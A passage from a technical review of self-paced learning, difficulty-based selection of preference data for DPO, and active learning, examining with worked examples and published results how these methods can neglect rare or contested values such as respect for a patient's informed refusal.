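Meng and colleagues' own experiment shows a possible drawback. They trained detectors for 239 categories of video, using noisy labels taken from titles and descriptions, and stopped raising λ after about 100 iterations. Plain self-paced learning had slightly higher precision than ordinary training in its top five videos (0.793 against 0.782), but lower mean average precision, which covers the whole ranking (0.414 against 0.469). A learner that recognised typical birthday parties but missed unusual ones would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

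A fixed training budget has much the same effect as early stopping. In the earlier example, twenty rounds at full emphasis cut a loss of 1.2 to 0.15. If the refusals enter only for the last five rounds, and the model learns nothing about them before that, their loss ends at 0.71. Twenty more rounds would cut it to 0.09, but would double the training budget.

The neglect can also last if training settles in a bad local minimum. A convex problem has a single valley, so the order of the examples can't change where full training ends up. Neural networks have many valleys, and the examples studied first may determine which one the model enters. This could hurt the examples introduced late, although Kumar and colleagues proposed the method because easy-first training seemed to find better valleys. On whether curricula help at all, Wang and colleagues conclude "yes, but not always".

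Limited capacity matters mainly when the loss is capped. Suppose a small model can lower its friendly-tone loss by 0.05 only by raising its refusal loss by 1.0. Under the ordinary objective, the friendly-tone examples would lower the total loss by 40 and the refusals would raise it by 150, so training would avoid the change. With a cap of 1.0, the refusals are already above the cap, so their rise adds nothing to the objective and training makes the change. Once the cap is removed, a small model that reaches its best available solution ends up where random selection would have taken it. That solution may still serve some values badly, but not because of self-paced learning.

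*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also applied a version of self-paced training to preference data, using about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 35,000 from OpenAssistant. The training order set by the model's progress closely resembled fixed easy-to-hard schedules. The tests were general benchmarks of chat quality, which average over whatever values the prompts involve, so the scores can't show whether training neglected any of those values.

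### What the cap protects against

The zero gradient that excludes examples of informed refusal from training also excludes bad records, which is how Meng and colleagues explain the method's robustness to outliers.

In the example pool, protection against recording errors helps only a little. If the 50 misrecorded comparisons resemble the 800 correct ones about friendly tone, ordinary training would settle on a probability of 800/850, or 0.94, for the friendlier reply, while a capped learner could get closer to 1. The harm from excluding the refusals is larger, because the model is left giving a probability of 0.30 to the reply that raters prefer. The benefit would outweigh the harm if errors were far more common, or if most of them fell on one value.

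The defence assumes that errors have higher losses than valid examples. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proves a version of this for classification. Among examples with the same recorded label, the correctly labelled ones have smaller losses if the model is already close to the truth and the noise leaves the true label dominant. The result doesn't extend to comparisons between classes, so the paper recommends selecting examples class by class.

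*Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) found that wrongly labelled images in a common class tended to have smaller losses than correctly labelled images in a rare one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other, on skin images with 20% label noise. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of two of the rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero.

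This is the clearest evidence that low-loss selection can completely exclude a minority, and it matches the case where refusals and errors both have a loss of 2.5. However, it comes from image classes and from a filter that doesn't need to readmit hard examples. A rising threshold would have readmitted them, along with the noise.

### Difficult for whom

A self-paced learner measures an example's difficulty by its loss under the current model, which may be wrong. *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall and Amir, 2018) distinguishes this local difficulty from global difficulty, which is the example's loss under the best possible model.

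A stripped-down version of their regression result shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a learner is estimating a single number, its estimate is a distance d from the best one, and each observation lies a distance Ψ above or below the best estimate, with equal chances. The loss is the squared gap between estimate and observation. After one gradient step of size η, the squared distance to the best estimate has shrunk on average by

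4η(1 − η) · d² − 4η² · Ψ²

Global difficulty appears only in the second term, and it always slows learning. With η = 0.1 and d = 1, the expected progress is 0.36 when Ψ is 0, 0.20 when Ψ is 2, and 0 when Ψ is 3.

Weinshall and Amir prove the general result for linear regression and, with some restrictions, for a standard kind of classifier. They also prove that among examples of equal global difficulty, those with a higher current loss speed up learning, provided the steps are small and, for regression, the data meet a condition on their spread. The ideal example therefore has a low loss under the best model and a high loss under the current one. Informed refusal fits that description. If the best model gave a probability of 0.99 to the preference raters intended, the loss on each refusal comparison would fall from 1.2 to 0.01, while the loss on a misrecorded comparison would rise.

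Easiest-first selection works when local and global difficulty are correlated, which Weinshall and Amir expect in noisy data. When the two are unrelated, they expect hardest-first selection to do better. The better order can also change during training. Their regression analysis shows that when the learner is very close to the best model, a higher current loss is associated with slower progress, because most of the remaining loss is irreducible.

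These theorems are about how fast training converges. Both problems are convex, so training without a curriculum reaches the same end point, and the theorems can't show that a value is lost for good. Global difficulty is also impossible to measure directly, because the best model is unknown. A stronger model's losses can stand in for it, but if that model was trained on the same pooled preferences, it may share the same blind spots.

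Even a curriculum that measured global difficulty perfectly, using the best model's losses, would start with what everyone agrees about and leave contested values until last. If half the raters chose each answer to the holiday question, it would remain globally hard, because no model can remove the loss caused by their disagreement.

### Spreading the choice across groups

*Self-Paced Learning with Diversity* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2014) describes a narrower problem. Once a self-paced model has learned from a few examples of one kind, it has low loss on similar examples and keeps choosing them. When used to train a detector for birthday parties, the plain method kept picking indoor parties for most of the first ten rounds.

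Their reply was to divide the examples into groups and add a bonus for spreading the selection. Taking k examples from a group earns γ√k, where γ sets the size of the bonus. The i-th example from a group therefore adds γ(√i − √(i−1)), which equals γ/(√i + √(i−1)). So the learner sorts each group by loss and accepts the i-th easiest example if

loss < λ + γ / (√i + √(i−1))

The loss threshold is λ + γ for the first example from a group, λ + 0.41γ for the second, and λ + 0.16γ for the tenth. No example with a loss above λ + γ is selected.

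On a video task with ten positive examples per event, ordinary training scored 8.3 out of 100 in mean average precision. Self-paced learning averaged 8.6 over ten runs, and the diverse version 9.8. On a set of film clips, the scores were 58.2, 63.7 and 66.7. These are averages over whole test sets, so they don't measure how well each method detected outdoor birthday parties.

In the example pool, the outcome depends on the bonus and the grouping. With λ at 1.0 and the comparisons grouped by topic, a γ of 0.5 admits only two of the 150 refusals. A γ of 5 admits them all, because even the last has a threshold of 1.204. It also keeps out every misrecorded comparison, since these are filed under friendly tone and rank behind 800 easier comparisons in that group. If the pool is instead split at random into two halves, with γ still at 5, the refusals in each half rank behind about 400 friendly-tone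 comparisons. The first refusal then has a threshold of 1.125, and none gets in. Jiang and colleagues anticipated this, suggesting that their method may not help if the groups don't reflect real variety in the data.

Rewarding diversity can also let in outliers. With λ at zero, the method picked a video of a bear climbing a rock as an example of rock climbing. In preference data, records from raters who had all misread the instructions might form their own group and receive the same bonus.

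Jiang and colleagues took groups from prior knowledge or from automatic clustering, and their results changed little between 32 and 256 clusters. Values may be harder to cluster than videos, because software that groups texts by overall similarity would probably put the informed and the misinformed patient together. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids clustering by treating each prompt as its own group. A judge ranks four responses to every prompt, and training moves from the pair with the widest gap in quality to the narrowest, so every prompt contributes something from the first stage. This protects rare topics, but not the less common answer to a shared question. Two raters who disagree about the holiday question have read the same prompt and the same responses, so only a record of who they are could put their choices in different groups.

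## Removing difficult preference data: what is gained and what is lost

Selective DPO permanently removes the hardest comparisons before the main training starts, whereas a self-paced learner with a rising threshold eventually trains on everything. Gao, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, where it raised scores on standard chat tests by a wide margin. Other papers now cite that result as a reason to discard difficult data, including *Learning More from Less* (2026), which drops the subtlest pairs from training data about charts.

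### How Selective DPO measures difficulty

Gao and colleagues first asked whether difficulty is a stable property of a comparison. They followed 300 held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback while training four language models, ten times each, on different samples of the data. For each comparison they recorded the learned step, which is the training step after which the preferred response's implicit reward stayed more than 0.4 above the other's. At a gap of 0.4, the model gives the recorded preference a probability of about 0.60. The comparisons were learned in much the same order in all forty runs, although the models ranged from 2 to 9 billion parameters.

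Finding a learned step means testing the model after every update, so the team switched to a cheaper measure, the loss on comparisons that a model hasn't trained on. Selective DPO works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train one model on each half with ordinary DPO.
2. Calculate the loss of every comparison under the model that did not train on it.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, which makes six reference models and three losses per comparison, and average the three.
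4. Keep the comparisons with the lowest average loss, and train a fresh model on them from easiest to hardest.

This held-out loss had a correlation of between 0.92 and 0.93 with the learned step in each of the four models.

Selective DPO measures the loss after a full training run in which every comparison had equal weight, so a value that is hard at first but learnable from a random half of the data will have a low loss by then. Suppose that training on 75 of the informed-refusal comparisons in the example pool brings the loss on the other 75 down from 1.2 to 0.1. The refusals would then rank ahead of the friendly-tone comparisons and survive. The filter also runs only once, so a value's loss can't stay high because earlier rounds gave it little weight. The filter deletes whatever remains hard after ordinary training, whether because it is rare, too subtle for the model, contested or misrecorded.

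Removing high-loss records distorts contested comparisons even if the reference models are perfect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer to the holiday question, and the reference models have learned exactly that. A record of the more common choice has a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51, and a record of the less common choice has a loss of −log 0.4, or 0.92. Any cut-off between those losses deletes every record of the less common choice and keeps every record of the more common one. The new model then trains on a unanimous preference, whereas keeping a random half of the records would have left the split at about 60 to 40.

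### What the win rates show

In the main test, Gao and colleagues trained models on the easiest half of UltraFeedback and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 12.5% under ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. The published abstract gives the gain as 9–16%, meaning percentage points.

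Some of that gain came from longer replies, a tendency the researchers list among the method's limitations. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long replies, still rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, the win rate rose from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

These figures compare half the data with all of it, so they don't show whether a random half would have done as well. Another experiment comes closer to testing that. The team used a reward model to score models at intervals during training on comparisons in random order, comparisons ordered from easy to hard, or only the easiest comparisons, shuffled. Halfway through training, a random-order run has seen a random half of the data. Training on easier comparisons did better for all four models on both datasets.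 Shuffling the easy ones made little difference, so leaving out the hard comparisons mattered more than the order.

In the easy-to-hard runs on UltraFeedback, win rates fell by 9.4% once training reached the hard comparisons. A developer who stopped a self-paced schedule at its best win rate would therefore have stopped before the model learned from those comparisons.

### Why the hardest comparisons did harm

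Gao and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, mislabelled data, by reversing the recorded preference in the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k, and training Mistral on the result. Performance still dropped. Mixing random comparisons into every batch didn't help, nor did changing the size of the training steps.

Reversing the hard labels could help only if more than half of them were wrong, because it turns an error rate of e into 1 − e. If 30% were wrong, 70% would be wrong afterwards. Comparisons on which raters split evenly would still be split evenly. The researchers also tried reversing only the labels in UltraFeedback that a strong reward model classified as wrong, which raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5% to 13.1% and Llama's from 15.5% to 15.9%. Together, the two tests make it unlikely that most of the hard labels were wrong, but a substantial share still could be.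 The tests also provide little evidence about how much raters disagreed.

The paper's explanation is that the hardest comparisons exceed the model's capacity. The paper trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, adding comparisons from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to the win rate. The curve peaked at 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. A larger model may therefore be able to learn a value that a smaller one has to give up, but even the easiest 81% of the data can leave a lot out. If the refusals in the example pool kept their loss of 1.2, that share would include all 800 friendly-tone comparisons but only ten of the 150 refusals.

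The paper's appendix shows nine comparisons from Argilla-7k. In the three easiest, the rejected reply reads like an excited toddler's babble. The middle three come from around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline. They are correctly labelled but involve demanding tasks, such as adding two very long numbers and translating from Japanese into Filipino. The researchers consider two of the three hardest mislabelled. In one, a short, correct answer to a punctuation exercise was rejected in favour of a reply that went on to describe a ferry route. Keeping only the easiest half of the data would remove both the mislabelled comparisons and the correctly labelled ones that require arithmetic or a less common language. Nine comparisons are too few to show how much of the removed data is mislabelled, and none involves a moral disagreement.

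### The cost in mathematics

The clearest loss appeared on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics problems. Gao and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO on all comparisons | Selective DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

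When the team kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, Mistral's score recovered to 28.6. They had chosen the 50% cut-off based on the win-rate experiments, which gave no sign of a problem with mathematics.

The paper offers two explanations. One is that mathematics problems tend to be difficult examples, so the filter removed them. The other is that GSM8K requires answers in a fixed format, and the Mistral model often found the right number but gave it in a conversational style. The first explanation implies that the model lost a skill, and the second that it mainly lost the habit of following a format. The paper doesn't report how many failures were of each kind. The recovery at 60% fits both explanations, because the restored comparisons could have taught either arithmetic or terse answers.

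Elsewhere the changes were small and mixed. Selective DPO's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning was 2.1 points below ordinary DPO's for Mistral, 1.3 below for Llama and 0.8 below for Gemma, but 0.6 above for Qwen. With 60% of the data, Mistral's average was 1.6 points above its ordinary DPO score.

The fall to 14.5 has also been hard to reproduce. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral with Selective DPO using the original difficulty scores. The model scored 28.5 on GSM8K, against 30.5 with ordinary DPO. Every GSM8K score they report is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions. On a test of that size, the two-point gap would be four questions. The size of the original drop may depend on details of one training run or on how the test extracted answers.

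Neither paper compares these scores with those from training on a random half of the data, so the drop in scores doesn't quite meet the definition of neglect. Ordinary DPO had already lowered Mistral's score by ten points. Training on a random half might have lowered it less, in which case the comparison with full training understates the filter's effect.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

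Pang and colleagues dispute that difficult comparisons are useless. They call a comparison difficult if language models gave its two responses similar ratings. In UltraFeedback, about half of the pairs have ratings less than one point apart. But like Gao's team, they found that ordinary DPO did worse when trained on such pairs. They trained Llama on 5,000 comparisons from each of three levels of difficulty, and its win rate fell as the ratings got closer.

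They attribute this to the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between two responses. When the responses are nearly identical, training can lower the probability of both, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Their method, MixDPO, therefore applies DPO to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5 and uses the other 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the preferred response. With MixDPO, Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO. Stopping before fine-tuning, which amounts to discarding the difficult pairs, gave a lower rate.

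The benefit has limits. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. Moving about half of the dataset into the fine-tuning stage lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 3.8%. Even so, some of the harm that Gao and colleagues attribute to the model's capacity may come from the training formula. Fine-tuning would also treat a contested question differently. If 60% of the records preferred the plain answer to the holiday question and 40% preferred the aunt answer, a model that fitted them well would write the plain answer about 60% of the time and the aunt answer about 40%.

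### Keeping only the hardest tenth

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, by Qi, Xu and Jin, does nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. It uses a model that has already had preference training to calculate the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other one, and keeps the 10% of comparisons where this gap is smallest. These are the comparisons with the highest DPO loss, because the loss always falls as the gap grows. Selective DPO deletes the comparisons with the highest loss, though it uses a different model to rank them.

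The rule uses the signed gap, so it first selects the pairs that the model most confidently ranks the wrong way round. The paper defends the rule as a search for near-ties, where the model is least certain, but this argument assumes that the gap isn't negative, meaning that the model already ranks the pair correctly. If the ranking model gets more than a tenth of the dataset wrong, the selection will contain no correctly ranked pairs. Applied to the losses in the example pool, the rule would pick all 50 misrecorded comparisons and 50 about informed refusal. A random tenth would contain about 5 misrecorded comparisons and 15 about informed refusal.

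Qi, Xu and Jin did compare their selection with a random tenth. After DPO training on each of four datasets, it beat the random tenth on both AlpacaEval win rates every time, and the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons. They also trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which scores several abilities separately. On safety, their selection beat a random tenth by between 0.02 and 0.07 on all four datasets. The scores for reasoning were less favourable:

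| Training dataset | Hardest tenth | Random tenth | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| Skywork | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.835 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.706 |
| RLHFlow | 0.699 | 0.756 | 0.772 |

On Skywork, nearly all of the drop in the reasoning score from 0.835 to 0.614 comes from having less data. A random tenth of the data did almost as badly. On RLHFlow, the random tenth lost only 0.016, and the selection rule added a further loss of 0.057. So a rule that favours hard comparisons can also lead a learner to neglect something.

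### Why the studies disagree

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by treating one reward model, the oracle, as correct. They counted comparisons with a large gap in oracle reward as easy. Easier comparisons gave better results in reward modelling, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, especially with smaller models, and the advantage persisted when the researchers added noise to the rewards. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. This is good evidence for removing near-ties when there is one right ranking, but an oracle that gives each response a single reward cannot represent two groups of people who rank the responses differently.

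Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the definition of difficulty. The informed-refusal comparison could get three different treatments:

- Selective DPO deletes it if models trained on the rest of the data still can't predict it.
- Qi, Xu and Jin's rule puts it near the top of the list if the ranking model strongly favours urging treatment.
- A rule based on ratings keeps it as an easy case if the judge reads the whole conversation and rates the two replies far apart.

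Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, report that the gap according to an outside scorer and the gap according to the model often lead to contradictory assessments of the same data, and propose a measure that combines the two. Studies also differ on how closely the definitions match. Pang and colleagues found a clear correlation between rating gaps and held-out loss, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's rating gaps overlapped so much between easy and difficult comparisons that they did not reliably distinguish the two.

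Even rating gaps don't capture how complex a prompt is. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* measures this separately from the clarity of the preference, by how much a model's sampled replies vary in predictability. The two were almost unrelated in UltraFeedback, with a correlation of 0.12. A standard DPO model's win rate was 22.2% lower on complex prompts with unclear preferences than on simple prompts with clear ones. Among pairs with equally clear preferences, prompt complexity changed the win rate by up to 15%. By this measure, a prompt counts as complex if many different replies are plausible, which is probably true of many questions about how to live. The paper's self-paced method reorders such comparisons without having to delete them.

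The model being trained also matters. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* finds that a comparison that benefits one model may harm another. Qi, Xu and Jin, however, got similar results whichever of three model families they used for the ranking. These findings are compatible because models may agree on which comparisons are hard but differ in whether they can learn from them. The task matters too. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that the hardest examples worked best for reinforcement learning on mathematics, where answers can be checked and the question of whose preference a record reflects doesn't arise.

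The results may also depend on the judge. Pang and colleagues tested Selective DPO on the same base models as the original paper, using GPT-4.1 as the judge for AlpacaEval 2. For Llama, its win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary DPO, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for length (8.9% against 9.4%). For Mistral, its win rate was 5.5% in one table and 3.7% in another, compared with 4.7% for ordinary DPO, so the original gain of 16 points had almost disappeared. On a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, Selective DPO won only 1.1% of the time, which is so low that the training run may have failed.

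A direct test of methods that favor easy preference data against those that favor hard data hasn't settled which work better. Qi, Xu and Jin report beating a method they call SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues. But they describe SDPO as choosing comparisons by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, and Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO doesn't choose them that way.

### Minority tastes treated as noise

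In most of this work, any harm to minority views would be a side effect, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, set out to reduce the influence of minority preferences on image generators. They count both annotators' mistakes and "valid but niche preferences" as minority preferences. Their example of the second kind is a pair of pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Of the 25 people they asked, 18 preferred one and seven preferred the other.

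Their method, Adaptive-DPO, multiplies the loss of each comparison by

weight = 1 / (1 + k · c · s)

Here k is a positive constant. The quantity c is high when the current model and averaged versions of its earlier states give the recorded choice a low probability, and s is the variance of their reward gaps. If k = 1, for example, a comparison with c = 0.9 and s = 2 gets a weight of 0.36. A second term in the loss pushes the model to be more confident about majority choices.

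Suppose the seven dissenting choices get that weight and the other 18 keep a weight of 1. The dissenters then count as 2.5 people, and the model learns an 88% preference from a group that split 72 to 28. Standard training would already have favored the larger group, so the weighting adds to the neglect that averaging causes.

Because the formula multiplies c by s, it largely spares some of the records that the model gets most wrong. If c is 0.9 but the predictions barely change, with s at 0.05, the weight is 0.96. A taste that the model consistently predicts wrongly would keep most of its influence, while one on which its predictions fluctuate would lose it. This is an odd way to separate mistakes from tastes, and the researchers' first check of the measure doesn't test whether it can separate them. They reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset of image preferences and showed that the reversed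 labels tended to get high values of c · s. All of those labels were errors by construction, and the paper notes that random reversals differ from real minority preferences.

Zhang and colleagues have reason to worry about errors. Reversing 20% of the labels cut one model's score on ImageReward, an automatic measure of image quality, from 0.16 to 0.00. But ImageReward gives each picture a single score, so a generator can't earn a higher score by pleasing the seven people in addition to the 18.

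### Whose preferences were removed

An average win rate can rise sharply while a model gets worse for some people. Suppose 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts depend on a particular value. If a model used to win five of those and now wins none, its overall win rate falls by 0.6 points, a drop that a gain of 16 points elsewhere would hide. The judge also gives one verdict per prompt, so a reply that only a minority of readers would prefer counts as a loss. Gao and colleagues found the damage to mathematics because they ran a mathematics test, but none of their tests measured respect for an informed refusal.

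Language models, rather than people, rated much of this data. They produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so the deleted half doesn't record the preferences of any group of human raters. Current practice is often similar. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating four responses to each prompt, having another model score them from 1 to 10, and pairing the best with the worst. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. For safety pairs, a lead of 1 point was enough. If the scoring model gave the two answers to the holiday question an 8 and a 7 because both seemed reasonable, the pair would be dropped, however strongly families might disagree about it.

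The papers on Selective DPO, MixDPO and the smallest reward gaps describe their difficult or selected comparisons through examples, response lengths and overlap with other methods, but none breaks them down by person, group or value. Researchers could do this with data that record who answered, such as PRISM, by applying each filter and comparing the share of records that each group loses. The study of Co-teaching on skin images made this kind of count for each class.

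## Asking people only where the model is unsure

A learner that chooses which comparisons people label usually does so by uncertainty sampling, which selects the comparisons the model is unsure about. The comparisons it skips never get an answer, so nobody can check afterwards whose preferences are missing. With a filter that runs on finished data, someone can still count the deleted records by group.

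The case for asking only where the model is unsure is clearest when the model just has to find a cut-off. Suppose examples lie on a line, with the label − on everything left of some point and + on everything right of it. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, points out that a learner can ask about the middle example, set aside the half whose labels the answer settles, and repeat. This search needs about 20 labels where random selection needs a million, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Each question is about an example next to the current estimate of the cut-off, where the model is least sure.

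### The group that nobody is asked about

The search works because the labels change from − to + only once. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a counterexample in which they change more than once. Four groups of examples lie along a line, with the third at its centre. The model can only choose a threshold, predicting − to the left of it and + to the right.

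| Group, left to right | Share of data | True label | Threshold in the middle of the third group | Threshold between the first and second groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | − | Right | Right |
| Second | 5% | + | All wrong | Right |
| Third | 5% | − in the left half, + in the right half | Right | Left half wrong |
| Fourth | 45% | + | Right | Right |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner ends up with the worse threshold in four steps:

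1. It labels a few random examples to get started. The outer groups hold 90% of the data, so these examples often all come from there.
2. Any threshold between the two outer groups fits those labels. The learner puts its threshold near the middle of the gap, which is inside the third group.
3. It asks about the nearest unlabelled example, which is also in the third group. The answers draw the threshold towards the point where that group changes from − to +.
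4. Every later question lands in the third group too, because the nearest example is always there.

The learner settles at 5% error when 2.5% is possible. It predicts − for the whole second group and never asks about it, so collecting more labels this way doesn't help. Random selection would reveal the mistake. In 1,000 random labels, about 50 would come from each small group, so the threshold on the left would make about 25 errors and the learner's threshold about 50.

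The claim about unlimited labels assumes an unlimited supply of fresh examples. In a fixed pool of 100,000, the learner would use up the third group after about 5,000 questions and then have to ask about examples outside it.

The first few labels matter a lot. A random label misses the second group with probability 0.95, so ten of them all miss it with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. This probability falls to 0.08 with fifty random labels and to 0.01 with ninety. For a group that makes up one example in a thousand, reaching 0.01 takes about 4,600 labels.

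The same thing could happen to respect for informed refusal. Suppose a model scores how plainly a patient's message states the risks of refusing treatment. It accepts the patient's decision if the score is above a threshold and explains the risks if it is below. Raters prefer the explanation when a message shows no grasp of the risks, and acceptance when it spells them out. They also prefer acceptance for patients who understand the risks but say little about them, such as a retired nurse who mentions her old job and declines in one line, but her message gets a low score. If no early label comes from this group of patients, the model will keep explaining the risks to them, and no rater will see those conversations because the model's predictions about them are confident.

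The better threshold also has a drawback, because it accepts the decisions of some people in the third group who have misunderstood the risks. A more flexible model could treat the nurses separately, but it would need labels from them to learn that it should.

Dasgupta describes learners that avoid this problem. They keep every threshold that the labels haven't ruled out, and ask about any example that two of those thresholds label differently. Some of the remaining thresholds lie to the left of the second group and some to the right, so the learner asks about that group. When all the thresholds give an example the same label, the learner keeps it in the training set with that label, so the training set has the same make-up as the population.

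Nobody can list all the language models that fit a set of labels. A committee of networks, like the hundred that Asghari and colleagues used, is a rough substitute. But if each network puts its threshold halfway between the nearest − and the nearest +, all hundred will give the same wrong answer about the retired nurse. Other remedies include importance weighting and Dasgupta and Hsu's own method, which draws random examples from clusters of similar data.

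Active learning also saves fewer labels when people disagree. Write ν for the error rate of the best possible model and ε for the extra error a developer will tolerate. According to Dasgupta's survey, random selection needs a number of labels roughly proportional to ν/ε² when ε is small, and on some problems every active learner needs at least on the order of ν²/ε². Ignoring constants, active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels on those problems by at most a factor of 1/ν. That factor is 40 if the best model is wrong 2.5% of the time, but 2.5 if raters split 60 to 40 on every question, since even the best model is then wrong 40% of the time.

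### Unsure or confidently wrong

Uncertainty sampling can favor some hard-to-learn values. In the example pool, the model gives the raters' choice on informed refusal a probability of 0.30, which has an entropy of 0.61. For friendly tone, the probability is 0.82 and the entropy is 0.47. If people label the 100 comparisons with the highest entropy, all 100 will be about informed refusal, compared with an average of 15 under random selection.

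If the model has learned refusal even less well and gives the raters' choice a probability of 0.10, the entropy falls to 0.33, below that of friendly tone, and none of the 100 labels goes to informed refusal. Refusal stops getting labels once the probability drops below 0.18, where the two entropies are equal. In this example, a value gets the whole budget at a loss of 1.2 but nothing at 1.8. An easiest-first filter gives a value less weight as its loss rises, whereas uncertainty sampling raises the value's priority up to a point and then lowers it, so the values that the model has learned worst can go without labels.

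### How often random selection wins

Uncertainty sampling can also fail for a reason that doesn't depend on an overlooked group. In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023) study linear classifiers, for which asking about the examples closest to the model's boundary amounts to uncertainty sampling. They prove that this can do worse than choosing examples at random when the data have many more dimensions than there are labels. The result holds even if every label is correct and the learner picks its questions using the true boundary, provided that few of the labelled examples were chosen at random and the data include many examples close to that boundary.

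Suppose one feature decides the label and 999 others are irrelevant. Examples near the boundary are almost identical on the feature that matters, but they differ as much as any other examples on the irrelevant ones, so a classifier trained on them picks up mostly noise. In a simplified version of the paper's bounds, the weight on irrelevant features divided by the weight on the deciding one is about

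√(d/n) / m

where d is the number of dimensions, n the number of labels, and m the typical distance of a labelled example from the boundary. With 1,000 dimensions and 100 labels, the ratio is 3.2 if m is 1, and 32 if m is 0.1.

Țifrea and colleagues then tested 15 real datasets from fields such as finance and chemistry, after balancing the classes and removing examples that a linear model got wrong. On most of them, random selection beat margin-based sampling more often than not across a broad range of small labelling budgets, while margin-based sampling did better at large ones. Mixing random questions into the margin-based selection didn't fix its poor performance at small budgets. The proof covers only linear models, although the team also saw poor results with neural networks on images. The experiments measured overall error, so they show that uncertainty sampling can waste labels, but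 not that a minority is worse off because of it.

One study of text classification looks more reassuring. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019) reports more than 2,300 experiments on eight datasets of between 120,000 and 3.6 million texts, and measures how evenly the selected texts were spread over the classes. With FastText, a small neural classifier, entropy-based selection produced nearly even samples. On DBPedia, for instance, the spread was 2.51 out of a possible 2.64. With naive Bayes, an older method, individual batches were often lopsided, but the final samples were balanced.

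However, the trapped learner in the four-group example would pass this test. All its later questions fall in the third group, where half the labels are − and half are +, so its sample would look balanced while missing the second group. Also, all eight datasets had equally common classes, so the study couldn't show what happens to a rare class.

Another result from the study is better evidence against the trap. If luck in the first few labels decided which texts a learner selected, different starting samples would lead to very different selections. With FastText on DBPedia, selections from different starting samples shared 80% of their texts, almost the same as the 81% for repeated runs from one starting sample. Naive Bayes did depend on the starting sample. On one set of Yelp reviews, its selections shared 16% of their texts when the starting samples differed and 100% when they were the same.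 A group so rare that every starting sample missed it wouldn't affect these figures.

### Who gains from the questions

Few experiments measure how a selection rule affects different people. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, using personas, which are invented people described by written profiles. A small language model read each profile and predicted which of two responses that person would prefer. The team's Africa collection has 77 personas with 612 comparisons each. Each selection method could reveal the true answers to 20% of the comparisons, and the team used the model's predictions for the rest.

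A persona's score is 100 minus the average squared error of these answers, expressed as a percentage. A revealed answer therefore counts as zero error. The worst-served tenth are the personas with the lowest scores under each method. The last column is calculated from the mean scores.

| How the 20% is chosen | Mean score | Worst-served tenth | Share of the model's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
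| No answers revealed | 81.87 | 77.05 | 0% |
| APL (largest predicted gap) | 82.86 | 78.50 | 5% |
| Random | 85.53 | 81.81 | 20% |
| Entropy (uncertainty sampling) | 86.75 | 81.83 | 27% |
| BAL-PM (disagreement and variety) | 87.02 | 83.36 | 28% |
| Disagreement among three larger models | 87.37 | 83.60 | 30% |
| The method of Ding and colleagues | 90.38 | 87.53 | 47% |
| True errors known in advance | 96.75 | 94.61 | 82% |

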